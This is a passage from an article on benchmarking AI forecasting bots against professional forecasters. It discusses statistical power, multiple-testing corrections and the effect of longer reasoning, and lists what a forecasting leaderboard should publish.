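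Splitting the 99 questions by salience and horizon would leave about 25 in each group. With so few questions, a test could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 10 points, half of the Pros' lead in Q2 2025. That would have been enough to show that the bots were far behind in 2025, but it isn't enough to show where a nearly equal bot team is strong or weak. FutureEval's spring questions also can't fill the long-horizon groups, because they all resolved between January and May. Pooling several seasons would add questions to the short-horizon groups, but the bots change from one season to the next.

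Metaculus also surveyed the bots' developers and tested 33 features of their bots for links to performance. Four had p-values below 0.05, where chance alone would produce one or two, and none was significant after correction for multiple testing. In another comparison, eight models were each paired with a version of the same model set to reason for longer. The longer-reasoning version did better in all eight pairs, which would happen 0.4% of the time if each result were a coin flip. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests because all the pairs answered the same questions.

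### What a leaderboard should publish

- The question groups, their weights and the date on which the organizers fixed them.
- For each group, the number of questions and of separate events, both sides' Brier scores, and the difference with an interval based on resampling events.
- The total under the chosen weights and under at least one alternative.
- The smallest gap that each group and the total could detect with 80% power.
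- The number of entries and comparisons, and which results survive correction.
- The reference forecast, the time of its price and the score for copying it.
- The log score and calibration next to the Brier score, as Paleka and colleagues recommend.
- Every forecast and outcome, with event labels, so that readers can apply their own weights.
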